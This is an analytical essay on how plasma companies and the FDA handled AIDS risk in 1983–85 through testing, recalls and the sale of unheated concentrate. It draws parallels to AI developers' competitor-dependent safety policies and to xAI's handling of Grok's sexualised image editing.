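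By December 1983 Dennis Donohue, who ran the FDA's blood division, thought it was time to require core testing for plasma. At a meeting of the FDA's advisers, Michael Rodell, who had moved from Hyland to Armour, proposed a task force that would report in three months. All the manufacturers had agreed on this proposal the evening before. Ojala told his colleagues that the task force was mainly meant as "a delaying tactic" against more testing. He also wrote that core testing would eventually be required. Donohue, whose agency relied on the industry for advice, was not entirely satisfied but accepted the task force.

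In March 1984, three of the task force's 11 members voted for core testing: Donohue, William Srigley of Hyland and John Hink of Cutter. Seven voted against, including Rodell, Marietta Carr of Alpha and people from the blood banks. A second FDA official apparently abstained. Rodell argued that testing and rejecting donors would cost several million dollars a year.

Just before the meeting ended, somebody recommended that no company begin testing. Carr was adamant that Alpha would not. Rodell said that Armour would use the test only if a competitor was using it to gain an advantage. Srigley said that he could not speak for Hyland's management, and Hink, by his own account, "parroted" him. But Hink had already started core testing at Cutter's plasma centres by December. Ojala had recommended expanding it as fast as possible for "a competitive advantage in the market place", and had noted that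 Cutter told the other companies nothing. Cutter was therefore close to meeting Armour's condition for using the test.

Most of this comes from Ojala and Hink, who were not neutral witnesses because their company expected to profit from the test. However, Donohue gave the Institute of Medicine a similar account of why the industry wanted the task force. Ojala also had little reason to make the delay sound worse than it was, since Cutter had taken part in it and he was writing a memo for colleagues.

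Companies that disliked the test had a commercial reason to refuse it together. As long as nobody tested, no doctor could choose a tested product and no company had to pay for testing. Members of the majority admitted that they would probably have to follow if any organisation started, so one company could have forced the others to act, as Alpha had done with donor screening. Cutter announced its testing in April 1984, but in the same month American scientists announced that they had discovered the virus, and interest moved to heat treatment and a direct test for the virus. Cutter stopped core testing at the end of October.

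### What Cutter thought the test was worth

In May 1984 Hink sent Cutter's managers a list of reasons for and against continuing. The company had already spent about $100,000, and further testing would add 30 cents to the cost of each litre of plasma. The "real expense" was the 15 per cent of plasma that failed. Cutter would have had to collect about 18 per cent more plasma to end up with the same usable amount. Many suppliers could not or would not follow the new procedures, and separating the rejected plasma was a burden on staff.

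Other objections concerned the test's value. It was not specific to AIDS, so Cutter might still have to withdraw products. A specific test was coming, and heat treatment might make core testing redundant. Rejecting donors with the core antibody would also remove many who had protective antibodies against hepatitis B, which might make the remaining pool more likely to transmit that disease.

Hink's reasons for continuing included fewer product withdrawals in future, better sales, and a way for Cutter to distinguish itself from its rivals. The test might reduce non-A non-B hepatitis too. He also wrote that Cutter had an obligation "to use all reasonable means to provide safe effective products".

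The $100,000 should not have counted against continuing, because stopping would not have recovered it. A more serious fault is that no item on the list, as the Infected Blood Inquiry summarises it, estimates how many infections the test might prevent. Hink could not have known the number, but he could have tried a range of guesses, as doctors could have done with latency. Because he put a price on each litre of plasma but not on a patient's infection, the financial costs were bound to look more certain than the benefit to patients.

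### Were the companies right to wait?

There were better reasons to wait than the phrase "delaying tactic" suggests. Concentrate was often in short supply, and patients with severe haemophilia depended on treatment. A test that rejected hundreds of healthy donors for every infected one might have made a shortage worse, and a much better test did eventually arrive. Blood banks also worried that people at high risk would give blood to find out whether they were infected.

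The case for waiting for a specific test was stronger in March 1984 than in January 1983. In January 1983 scientists had not found the cause of AIDS, so nobody knew how long the wait would be. It turned out to be 26 months. By March 1984 only another year remained. Cutter's seven months of core testing also make it hard to believe that the test was impracticable for a large manufacturer, though they do not prove that all four manufacturers could have discarded 15 per cent of their plasma at once without causing a shortage.

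The Institute of Medicine thought it would have been reasonable in January 1983 to require blood banks to test donations for hepatitis B core antibody and to ask male donors directly about sex with men. It found that blood bank officials and federal authorities had "consistently chose[n] the least aggressive option that was justifiable". The criticism is harsher for the whole series of decisions than for any single one, since each left patients with the least protection that officials could defend.

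### Why better donors could not make large pools safe

The manufacturers could have argued instead that screening donors would not protect most users of concentrate. If a pool combines 10,000 donations (*n*) from different donors, and one in 10,000 donors is infected (*p*), the earlier formula, 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, gives a 63 per cent chance that the pool is contaminated. Screening out half of the infected donors lowers that chance only to 39 per cent.

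The table gives the result for pools of 10,000 at two rates of infection. In the row labels, 62 per cent is the CDC's later figure for the core antibody test and 90 per cent is its earlier one.

| Infected donors removed | Pools contaminated if 1 donor in 10,000 is infected | Pools contaminated if 4 donors in 10,000 are infected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 98% |
| 50% | 39% | 86% |
| 62% | 32% | 78% |
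| 90% | 10% | 33% |

Screening works badly in the right-hand column because an average pool starts with four infected donations, and removing two or three of them usually leaves at least one.

Regular treatment increases the risk. If 39 per cent of lots are contaminated, a patient who uses ten different lots in a year has a more than 99 per cent chance of receiving at least one contaminated lot. Even if screening removes 90 per cent of infected donors and the lower rate of infection applies, the patient's chance over ten lots is 63 per cent, the same as from a single lot without screening.

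Removing half of the infected donors halves the risk for a person who receives blood from one donor, but it helps regular users of concentrate much less because their product is pooled from many donors. Donor questions and surrogate tests were therefore most useful to the blood banks, which resisted them most. Regular users of concentrate needed a treatment that acted on the whole pool, such as heating, or a product made from far fewer donors' blood, such as cryoprecipitate.

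Donor measures were still worth having for concentrate. Someone with mild haemophilia who needed one lot in a year benefited considerably from the fall from 63 to 39 per cent. The formula also treats a pool with one infected donation the same as a pool with ten, although less virus in a pool probably made infection less likely. But Alpha and the others could not reasonably cite donor measures as a reason to keep using unheated concentrate.

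### AI safeguards that depend on competitors

An AI developer's precautions may include more testing before release, filters that block dangerous requests, or a decision not to train a more powerful model yet. Much of the burden is delay, during which competitors may get ahead. Several developers have published policies on the precautions they will take against the most severe risks. OpenAI and Anthropic have each made some of their promises depend on what competitors do.

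OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in the version of April 2025, sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone to make a biological weapon. A model that reaches the "High" threshold must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before the company releases it. But if another developer releases a model with such abilities and no comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and it accepts three conditions:

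- it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it admits publicly that it is making the change;
- it keeps its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI reasons that a careless competitor could raise the danger to everyone and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could reduce it. Fortune (2025) reported that critics had singled out this clause. The third condition, which OpenAI included to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety", does not fully prevent one. If two developers each promised to stay slightly safer than the worst company in the market, both could still weaken their safeguards every time that company did. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, made a separate complaint about how much assurance OpenAI requires before it calls a safeguard sufficient,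 and judged on this ground that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped a 2023 commitment from the third version of its policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of ability. PC Gamer quotes Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, as saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company also blamed a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost, which described the change as weakening a cornerstone pledge.

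Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

In place of the old promise, Anthropic made commitments that depend on what its competitors do. If it is clearly ahead in building a model that could do most of its own research, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained or until it no longer has a significant lead. If all competitors at that level have strong protections, it will match them, and delay if necessary. If a single competitor adopts a much better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar cost,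 Anthropic will make a significant effort to copy it, but will not necessarily delay.

None of these duties covers a close race against at least one careless competitor, the situation Anthropic gave as its reason for changing the policy. In that case, it promises only to "strongly consider" a pause. Semafor reports that a board member welcomed the new flexibility as an alternative to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". But Odysseus had himself tied to the mast because he expected to be tempted, and a promise to pause is most useful when a company badly wants to continue.

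The comparison between AI developers and makers of concentrate is an inference. OpenAI compares unfavourably with Armour, because it may remove a precaution if a competitor does without it, whereas Armour would have added one if a competitor was gaining from it. Anthropic's promise to copy better precautions is closer to Armour's position and has the advantage of being public.

On the other hand, AI developers have a better reason than plasma companies did to consider what their competitors do. When Cutter rejected an infected donation, its patients were safer whatever Armour did. But someone who wants help with a biological weapon can use any capable model that will provide it, so one developer's safeguards prevent less harm once another offers the same ability without them. This argument doesn't apply to harm that a model does to its own users, such as encouraging their delusions, because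 a developer that prevents such harm makes its users safer whatever its competitors do.

Promises of this kind also require a developer to know what its competitors are doing. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether its conditions apply. Alpha and Armour had the same difficulty in March 1984, when they discussed core testing with Cutter's representative without learning that Cutter was already doing the tests.

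Anthropic has since taken a costly precaution, a six-week delay to its latest frontier model, without waiting for its competitors. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reported on 30 November 2026 that the company would use the time to develop new protections, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, might extend the delay if progress was unsatisfactory by January. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the delay applies to pre-training, the first and longest stage of building a model, and that OpenAI had echoed the call for guardrails. Amodei also wants legislation, and the principles he proposed include outside testing and a speed limit on AI that improves itself (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Such a law would remove much of the competitive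 disadvantage of caution, as a core-testing requirement would have done for plasma companies in 1983. Until there is one, Anthropic can end its delay whenever it decides it has made enough progress.

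## Deciding whether to recall a product that people depend on

The donor questions that American manufacturers introduced in early 1983 applied only to plasma not yet collected. Concentrate from earlier donations was already in warehouses, hospitals and patients' refrigerators. When some of those donors fell ill, the companies had to decide whether to recall the lots that contained their plasma.

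### The decisions of 1983

Alpha was the first of the firms to face a recall decision. In December 1982 its executive committee discussed three units of plasma from a person described in its notes as "the AIDS donor". The plasma had gone into at least one lot of concentrate, which contained 2,841 vials. According to the Infected Blood Inquiry, the committee agreed to tell the FDA and wait for its opinion.

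In February 1983 Alpha had a less certain case. A man in Dallas who had given plasma 11 times had swollen lymph nodes, a possible early sign of AIDS, but no diagnosis. Alpha's AIDS task force decided not to use any of his plasma that had not yet been pooled, but it released four lots of concentrate that already contained some. His plasma was as likely to be infected in those lots as in the unpooled units. But discarding the few unpooled units wasted little, while discarding the lots would have destroyed many other donors' plasma too.

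Hyland was more cautious in May, after learning that a donor had swollen lymph nodes and the T-cell abnormality common in AIDS patients. He belonged to a high-risk group but had denied this several times before giving plasma. Hyland recalled one lot of Autoplex, a clotting product for patients who no longer respond to ordinary Factor VIII, and held back the concentrates that contained his plasma. It told the DHSS that it had acted on its own initiative. Its evidence was only somewhat stronger than Alpha's had been in February.

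Cutter told the DHSS in early June that it had not yet had to make such a decision, and that it would rely mainly on advice from government health authorities. On 9 June, the FDA met the manufacturers in private to discuss recalls. Neither the CDC nor the National Hemophilia Foundation attended. By then the CDC knew of more than 1,500 Americans with AIDS, 15 of whom had haemophilia.

According to Hyland's note of the meeting, the FDA's view was that a recall policy must not interrupt supply or cause panic among patients. Steven Ojala of Cutter noted that one regular donor could contaminate a company's entire production for a year. Alpha's note mentions repeated discussion of "the potential for this wiping out a manufacturer totally economically". John Petricciani, who ran the FDA's biologics office, described recall as a social, economic, public relations and emotional issue, "not a scientific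 one". The meeting ended without agreement. Cutter was waiting for advice from the government, but the FDA apparently asked the companies to propose something "practical and achievable" before a public meeting in July.

The FDA's Blood Products Advisory Committee met on 19 July. The National Hemophilia Foundation had proposed that companies automatically recall any lot if one of its donors developed AIDS or showed strong signs of it. Michael Rodell, speaking for the manufacturers, warned that automatic recalls could seriously disrupt supply. Ojala proposed that each company decide case by case, in consultation with the FDA.

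The foundation's medical director, Louis Aledort, then presented its position, but said the foundation had adopted it before seeing the manufacturers' figures. A Canadian observer wrote that Aledort spoke "with some degree of embarrassment" and personally preferred something like Ojala's proposal. Nobody else at the meeting seems to have supported automatic recall. The committee recommended the case-by-case approach, and the FDA adopted it.

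Some of those present also doubted that concentrate was to blame. They pointed out that nearly all the haemophilia patients with AIDS had used different lots, and that many other people had used the same lots without developing it. However, the delay between infection and illness would explain why those other people were still well, and if many lots were contaminated, the patients who fell ill did not need to have shared one.

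### How likely was the worst case?

Rodell's warning rested on a calculation. A frequent plasma donor gave 40 to 60 times a year, so one person's plasma could be in as many as 50 pools. If that person developed AIDS and the companies recalled everything made from the past year's donations, they might lose between 25 and 250 million units of Factor VIII. (A unit is the amount in one millilitre of normal plasma.) The industry made about 800 million units a year. The number of such recalls that would use up a year's supply is therefore

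800 ÷ 250 = 3.2 at the top of the range

800 ÷ 25 = 32 at the bottom

People remembered the first figure, and the Canadian observer wrote that four donors might in theory jeopardise the world's supply. But a recall would have meant losing about 11 days' output at the bottom of the range, compared with almost four months' at the top.

Both results also assume that no two recalls overlap. If the four main companies had shared the 800 million units equally, each would have made 200 million, so a recall of 250 million was larger than one company's yearly output. A recall over a second donor at the same company could have removed little more. Recalls over three or four donors could have exhausted the supply only if those donors had sold plasma to different companies.

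A bigger gap in the argument was that nobody established how often the worst case would occur. The Institute of Medicine found no estimate in the minutes. The worst case was a donor who sold plasma about once a week for a year, whose donations went into as many pools as possible, and who then developed AIDS. By February 1984 American companies had withdrawn lots four times, and three of these withdrawals involved volunteer donors, who give much less often. Automatic recall would probably have led to more withdrawals, but these four suggest that the frequent paid donor was not typical.

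The same figures also supported a recall. Haemophilia patients each used roughly 40,000 to 65,000 units a year. At 50,000 units each, 250 million units would treat 5,000 people for a year. If one donor's illness could force a company to recall that much concentrate, one infected donor could also expose thousands of patients. The Infected Blood Inquiry observed that, on Rodell's reasoning, as few as four infected donors could contaminate the whole world supply. It concluded that regulators had let manufacture from large pools grow so large that it could not be allowed to fail.

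### A policy that nobody could apply

Two days after the July meeting, Dennis Donohue of the FDA summarised the new approach in a short memo, which the Institute of Medicine later published. When a donor might have AIDS, the decision about each lot should take account of three things:

- how specific the diagnosis was;
- how long after the donation the symptoms had appeared;
- how the loss of the lot would affect the supply of Factor VIII.

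These are sensible things to consider, but the Institute of Medicine found that none of them had "any operational content". Donohue did not say what counted as a good enough diagnosis, how many months between donation and illness made a lot suspect, or how large a loss of supply was too large. Two companies with the same facts could have made opposite decisions and both claimed to follow the policy.

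They would also have struggled to get the facts. Nobody knew how long AIDS took to develop after infection, and nobody could quickly find out how much of one donor's plasma was still in stock. Only a few states required doctors to report AIDS, and the Institute saw no sign that the CDC could legally give manufacturers its list of patients. A company might never learn that one of its donors was ill, and the Institute called the result "virtually a nonpolicy".

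Donohue's comparison of risk and benefit was faulty too. He thought that the risk of AIDS from a specific lot was "very, very small if it exists", and that the benefit of treating dangerous bleeds was far greater. But while other lots were available, patients could be treated without the suspect one. He should have compared using that lot with using another in its place, and switching had little downside. If the other lots were probably contaminated as well, switching would have achieved little, but that was a reason to consider a wider recall.

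British and American officials and manufacturers who met in February 1984 generally felt that companies should withdraw a batch if a donor definitely had AIDS, but not if he had only suggestive symptoms. They admitted that the scientific basis for this distinction "left much to be desired". Marietta Carr of Alpha, who attended, wrote that companies were making these decisions for emotional and political reasons.

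### Options that nobody analysed

The advisory committee had only two proposals in front of it, automatic recall and case-by-case decisions. Several others deserved study.

One option was a staged recall. Companies could have replaced older lots with new ones as plasma from screened donors became available. Some patients would have used unscreened product for a few more months, but nobody would have gone without treatment. The Institute of Medicine found no evidence that anyone at the FDA had considered this.

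Smaller pools would have addressed the cause of the supply problem. Companies could also have stored a regular donor's plasma and put several donations into the same pool. If they had combined ten donations at a time, someone who gave 50 times a year would have contributed to five pools instead of 50. On Rodell's figures, a recall would then have removed 2.5 to 25 million units. Storage would have cost money, and the change would have helped only with future lots. The Institute thought that manufacturers could have made pools up to 20 times smaller. Pooling had apparently not changed by December 1994, so Rodell presented a similar worst case to the same committee, this time about Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease, a fatal brain disorder.

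Patients could also have returned to cryoprecipitate for a time. The United States had too little of it to replace all concentrate at once, but switching children and people with mild haemophilia first would have left more concentrate for those with severe disease and made a recall easier to manage. In October 1983 the National Hemophilia Foundation suggested that blood centres in areas with little AIDS make more cryoprecipitate, including for other regions. The Institute found no sign that the FDA had carefully weighed the risks and benefits of a recall, or had explained why even a temporary shortage of concentrate was intolerable.

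In August 1983 the Assistant Secretary for Health, Edward Brandt, told Congress that one reason to reject a blanket recall was that safer concentrate would soon be available. That prospect could equally have supported a temporary ban, since the new supply would have ended any shortage sooner.

### Why officials hesitated

The Institute of Medicine did not conclude that the FDA should have ordered a recall. It thought that even suspending the licences for all concentrate might have been justified in July 1983, but that the facts "clearly did not compel such an aggressive approach". Most scientists were not yet convinced that anyone had identified the virus. Joseph Bove, who chaired the advisory committee, told Congress two weeks after its meeting that scientists did not know whether blood products could transmit AIDS. A sudden shortage might have caused deaths from bleeding, and the manufacturers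 suggested that they would reconsider producing concentrate at all if there were a general recall.

Officials also remembered what had happened to colleagues who acted early. The swine flu vaccination programme had embarrassed the government in 1976. Soon afterwards the FDA moved to ban saccharin, an artificial sweetener. The scientific evidence was good and the law required a ban, but the move hurt the agency politically. The Institute thought the FDA would have been at least as vulnerable politically if it had removed concentrate and AIDS had turned out not to spread through blood.

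This explains the officials' caution better than it justifies it, because embarrassing an agency does not harm patients. The danger of a shortage was a real reason to hesitate, but the FDA accepted the industry's account of that danger without any independent analysis, so it could not know how much weight to give it.

### A simple decision rule

The Institute of Medicine recommended that officials often use decision analysis, which weighs each possible outcome by its probability. In its simplest form, this requires three estimates for some fixed period, such as a year:

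- *p*, the probability that the product is dangerous;
- *A*, the number of people it will seriously harm if it is dangerous and stays in use;
- *B*, the number of people who will suffer comparable harm if it is taken away, including any harm from a substitute.

Removing the product does less expected harm than keeping it if

*p* × *A* > *B*, or equivalently *p* > *B*/*A*

Suppose 1,000 people with severe haemophilia use concentrate. If it carries a fatal infection, another year's use will infect one in ten of those not yet infected, or 100 people. Switching everyone to cryoprecipitate for the year will cause five extra deaths. *B*/*A* is then 5 per cent, so everyone should be switched if the chance that concentrate carries the infection is above 5 per cent. The table adds two variations. All the figures are invented.

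| Situation | Deaths if the product is infectious and stays in use (*A*) | Deaths from removing it (*B*) | Remove it if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryoprecipitate is available | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| There is no substitute | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| Cryoprecipitate is available, but 600 people are already infected | 40 | 5 | 12.5% |

Removal does not require proof in any of these cases. At a probability of 60 per cent it would have been the better choice in all three, even though a minister could truthfully have said that there was "no conclusive proof". The second row shows why the supply of cryoprecipitate mattered so much, since without a substitute the evidence against concentrate would have to be much stronger to justify removal. In the third row the case for removal is weaker because people who are already infected gain nothing from it, so a company that delays for long enough may be right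 that a recall would do little good.

The rule leaves out crippled joints and the loss of home treatment, and counting them would raise *B*. Waiting for better evidence may be sensible if the evidence will arrive soon and the harm in the meantime is reversible, but in July 1983 nobody knew when it would arrive, and HIV infection was permanent. People who would lose from a recall also have a reason to underestimate *p*. The Institute thought blood banks had done something like this when they chose an estimate of one AIDS case per million transfusions, which was low enough to justify doing little. It recommended separating the assessment of a risk from the decision about what to do.

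It also recommended that health authorities decide in advance what they will do when concern reaches a given level. The response should be proportionate to the risk and the quality of the evidence, and some triggers would only oblige officials to review their options. A company that sets a trigger early does so before it knows what a particular recall will cost. When the trigger is met, employees who want to act do not have to win the argument again against colleagues whose sales are at stake.

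For example, the FDA could have told companies to recall, within a week of a confirmed AIDS diagnosis, every lot containing plasma that the donor had given in the previous three years. It could have let them recall the lots in stages if the recall would remove more than a tenth of the national stock. Such a policy would have put a number on each of Donohue's considerations. The numbers might well have been wrong, but critics could have challenged them, and the FDA could have lengthened the three-year period as estimates of latency rose. Written triggers are less useful against a hazard that nobody has imagined, so a company also needs a way to call an urgent review when no trigger has been met.

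### Grok's image editing

In January 2026 the AI company xAI, now SpaceX Super Intelligence, had to decide whether to recall a product whose harm was publicly visible. The product was Grok, a chatbot available through its own app and through X, the social network also owned by Elon Musk. According to a lawsuit by the state of Virginia, reported by Rankin (2026) in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, Grok's image generation and editing became available to all users in December 2025. Users soon found that Grok would undress people in real photographs, including children, and the images spread on X.

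The company restricted the tool in steps:

- **29 December 2025.** X users got a feature for altering real photographs, according to an *Independent* report carried by Newswav.
- **Early January 2026.** X warned that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. Musk at first laughed at the images and praised the growth in X's users, as Harrison Dupré (2026), in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*, recounts.
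- **9 January.** xAI limited image generation and editing on X to paying subscribers. The separate Grok app still made images free of charge, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026).
- **14 January.** xAI said it had stopped Grok's account on X from editing real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis, for paying users too. It also promised blocks by location, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *xAI Moves to Rein in Grok After Backlash Over Explicit Images*.

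The separate app reportedly continued to undress people in images after 14 January, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit images were still on Grok's platform.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok produced between 29 December and 9 January. With the help of AI, it classified 65 per cent as sexualised, which implies about 3 million in total, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. The New York Times (2026) more conservatively estimated 1.8 million sexualised images of women, or 41 per cent of posts.

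In a sample of 20,000, chance could shift the 65 per cent figure by less than one percentage point, so the gap between the two estimates must come mostly from what each counted. The estimate for children rests on only about 100 images in the sample, and chance alone could make it a fifth too high or too low. The centre did not examine the original photographs or the users' requests, or establish whether anyone had consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. Some of the 3 million images may therefore have shown consenting or invented adults.

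Governments reacted within days. Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily banned Grok, and some bans ended after the company added safeguards, according to an entry in the OECD's *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images* (2026). Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation that could lead to a fine of up to 10 per cent of X's worldwide revenue. Legal proceedings have taken longer. Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies on 23 November 2026, and a European Commission investigation was still open in early December.

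### What the rule implies for Grok

For Grok, *p* was close to 100 per cent, because anyone could see the images on X. On the centre's estimates, each day of delay before 9 January meant about 270,000 more sexualised images, including some 2,100 of children. The main drawback of suspending photo editing was that users would lose a tool most had had for only a few days. Even if nine in ten of the images had been harmless, immediately suspending the editing of photographs of people would have been much better than waiting. xAI took 16 days to announce a restriction on such editing for all users of X. OpenAI had begun to roll back its sycophantic GPT-4o update four days after starting to release it.

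xAI has placed the responsibility on users. In July it sued a South Carolina man whom it accused of making child sexual abuse material with Grok, its first lawsuit of this kind, as Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, reported. After Virginia and Oregon sued, the company said that it had acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, and that it reports such people to the police.

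These users may well deserve prosecution, but their guilt doesn't settle whether a company should keep the tool available, because the people in the photographs suffer the same harm whoever is to blame. Haemophilia patients at least benefited from the product that endangered them, but someone whose picture a stranger alters gets no benefit and has not agreed to any risk.

The restriction of 9 January was badly aimed. According to eWeek's *Grok Restricts Image Generation After Backlash Over Explicit AI Imagery*, the vast majority of X's users could no longer make any images with Grok, however innocent. Paying users could still use it to undress people in images. Virginia argues in its lawsuit that the paywall "simply made that generation profitable", though it probably did reduce the number of images, and the company might have argued that payment details make offenders easier to trace. The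 restriction of 14 January was better because it targeted the harmful act.

### Steps short of switching a model off

Makers of concentrate could have limited the damage of a recall by staging it or by reserving scarce product for the patients who needed it most. The developer of a hosted AI model has more choices, and each imposes different costs on people who depend on the model:

- A rollback removes everything the new version did better. Businesses that have adapted their software to it must change it back. It works only if the earlier version does not have the same fault.
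- Suspending one feature leaves the rest of the model available. A shop that uses photo editing to improve pictures of its clothes would lose that tool, but could still use Grok to write the descriptions.
- Blocking one kind of request costs most users very little, but the filter will wrongly refuse some legitimate requests, such as a swimwear company's, and determined users will look for ways around it. Virginia alleges that people openly exchanged methods for evading Grok's limits and that Musk's companies were slow to respond.
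- Limits by user put the whole cost on those excluded, most of whom may have done nothing wrong. They make sense if the danger depends on who is using the model, or if a few users, such as hospitals, would suffer far more than others from losing it.
- Limits by country take the service away from everyone there. They also fail to protect residents from people abroad who edit their photographs.

A developer can start with the least disruptive of these steps that should stop the harm, and move to a broader one if it fails. If nobody knows yet which step will work, suspending the feature until a filter passes its tests is safer.

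xAI could also have set a trigger before launch, for instance that one confirmed sexualised image of a real child would suspend the editing of photographs of people. On the centre's figures, about one Grok image in 200 appeared to be a sexualised image of a child. Someone who checked 1,000 random images would have had a better than 99 per cent chance of finding at least one, so even modest checks would probably have met the trigger early.

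X apparently had little preparation of this kind. EU law requires it to assess the risks of its services, but none of its three annual reports mentioned Grok, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three members for most of 2025.

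## Withdrawing the old version once a safer one exists

A recall should be easier to justify once a safer replacement is available. Since people lose little by switching, even a small chance that the old version is dangerous is reason enough to remove it. Yet Cutter and the Canadian Red Cross both kept distributing unheated concentrate for months after they could have supplied the heated kind.

### New rules for donors but not for old stock

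On 24 March 1983 John Petricciani of the FDA sent letters to blood banks, plasma centres and manufacturers, asking them to keep out donors at high risk of AIDS. He required more of plasma centres, which had to weigh donors before each donation, examine them for swollen lymph nodes and label any plasma from a high-risk donor. But he did not say what to do with plasma already collected from unscreened donors, or with concentrate already made from it.

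The Institute of Medicine could not determine what legal force the letters had. Petricciani wrote "we request" in some places and referred to "compliance" in others. A cautious manufacturer could have taken the mixed wording as a reason to set aside its older stock, but the Institute did not find that companies rushed to recall products. It also could not tell how much of the stock was unscreened, because some companies had begun to question donors months earlier.

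The Institute concluded that, even while the science is uncertain, any step to make new blood products safer should prompt a systematic review of existing stock, which is presumably less safe. A company that follows this rule may still keep selling its old stock, but someone has to make that decision and give reasons for it. The Institute saw no sign that the FDA had seriously considered the matter in March 1983.

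### The change to heat-treated concentrate

Hyland received its American licence for heated Factor VIII in March 1983, and the other three companies received theirs in January and February 1984. The FDA had evidence that the heated products still stopped bleeding. Nobody could yet test whether heat destroyed the cause of AIDS, so the companies could not claim on their labels that heated concentrate was safer. The FDA left the old licences in force, which allowed each company to sell both heated and unheated concentrate.

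Many doctors were slow to switch to heated concentrate. They worried that heating might alter the Factor VIII protein, causing patients to develop antibodies against it that would stop the concentrate from working. Heated concentrate also reportedly cost patients more. And since companies had designed the process to prevent hepatitis, doctors saw little point in it for patients who already had hepatitis.

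The case for switching to heat-treated concentrate became much stronger in autumn 1984. On 29 September, Jay Levy and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* that heat could inactivate retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, in Factor VIII concentrate. In October, the CDC described an experiment with Cutter in which scientists added the AIDS virus to concentrate and could no longer detect it after 24 hours of heating. The National Hemophilia Foundation's advisers urged doctors to "strongly consider" switching, but warned that protection against AIDS was still unproven.

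Miles, Cutter's parent company, told the Institute of Medicine that 40 per cent of the Factor VIII it shipped in 1984 was heat-treated, and 99 per cent in 1985. Most of what it shipped in 1984, the year it launched the safer product, was therefore untreated. If Cutter made a quarter of the industry's 800 million units, the 1 per cent still untreated in 1985 would fill 8,000 vials of 250 units.

The FDA did not require a recall of all unheated concentrate until 1989, when the manufacturers had already acted on their own. The Institute accepted that before October 1984 the agency would have struggled to ban only the unheated product because of AIDS, since it could not show that the heated product carried less risk of AIDS, but it could have cited hepatitis instead. After October the FDA had a much better case, and the Institute thought the agency could have sped up the switch to heated concentrate.

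### Cutter's exports

Cutter launched its heated Factor VIII, Koate-HT, in February 1984. A *New York Times* investigation in 2003 found that it later shipped more than 100,000 vials of unheated concentrate, worth over $4 million. According to CBS News' *Bayer Sold HIV-Risky Meds*, which summarised the investigation, the buyers were in Argentina, Hong Kong, Indonesia, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore and Taiwan. At least 100 people with haemophilia in Hong Kong and Taiwan contracted HIV after using the old product. Some may have caught it before February 1984, so the figure does not measure the harm done by the later sales.

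Many of the company's papers became public through lawsuits against Bayer, which owned Miles. The collection at the UCSF Industry Documents Library focuses on sales in Asia and may lack papers that would help the company, but Cutter's own staff wrote the plans and minutes.

Cutter's *1985 Far East Region Preliminary Marketing Plan* is the most revealing of them. Cutter expected a surplus of unheated Koate and wanted to sell as much as possible, "even at marginal prices". The same plasma also yielded albumin, another medicine, and Koate sales helped cover the shared cost. The company had no immediate plans to introduce the heated version in the region, where AIDS had "not become a major issue", but would do so if necessary "to defend against fear of AIDS".

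The planners argued that hepatitis B was so common in Taiwan, where 16 per cent of people carried it, that local blood was about as risky as American concentrate. This might have been true of hepatitis B, but they gave no reason to think that Taiwanese donors were as likely as American ones to carry the cause of AIDS. They should also have compared both products with the heated concentrate that Cutter had and could have offered instead.

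Very little profit was at stake in the region. The plan puts 1984 sales of the 250-unit vial at $373,000 and the gross profit on Koate at 3 per cent of sales, or about $11,000 on that vial size.

On 26 October 1984 Cutter's president, Ryan (1984), told American doctors that the company was immediately converting all Koate production to the heated form. The same day its product manager, Peterson (1984), told the sales force in *Conversion to Koate-HT* that about a month's supply of unheated product remained and that some doctors still wanted it. If a customer asked to exchange old stock for new, sales staff were to transfer the old vials to a customer who preferred them rather than return them to Cutter. Peterson added that Cutter had enough heated Koate to supply existing and new customers at once.

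Three weeks later Cutter still had too much of the old product. Minutes of its Biological Coordinating Committee (1984) record that staff were choosing which unheated lots were worth heating, since heating would reduce their strength. Someone suggested heating two strong lots reserved for Canada and sending Canada weaker ones instead. A member was to check again whether foreign markets could take more of the surplus.

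Wood (1984), a manager at Cutter's international office in Germany, recorded in December that staff should make "every effort" to sell the old product in Britain. If Britain switched completely to the new one, they would consider offering the old product to Eastern Europe at a reduced price. In January the Biological Coordinating Committee (1985) heard that unheated Koate was selling steadily, and asked for a forecast of when each type would run out.

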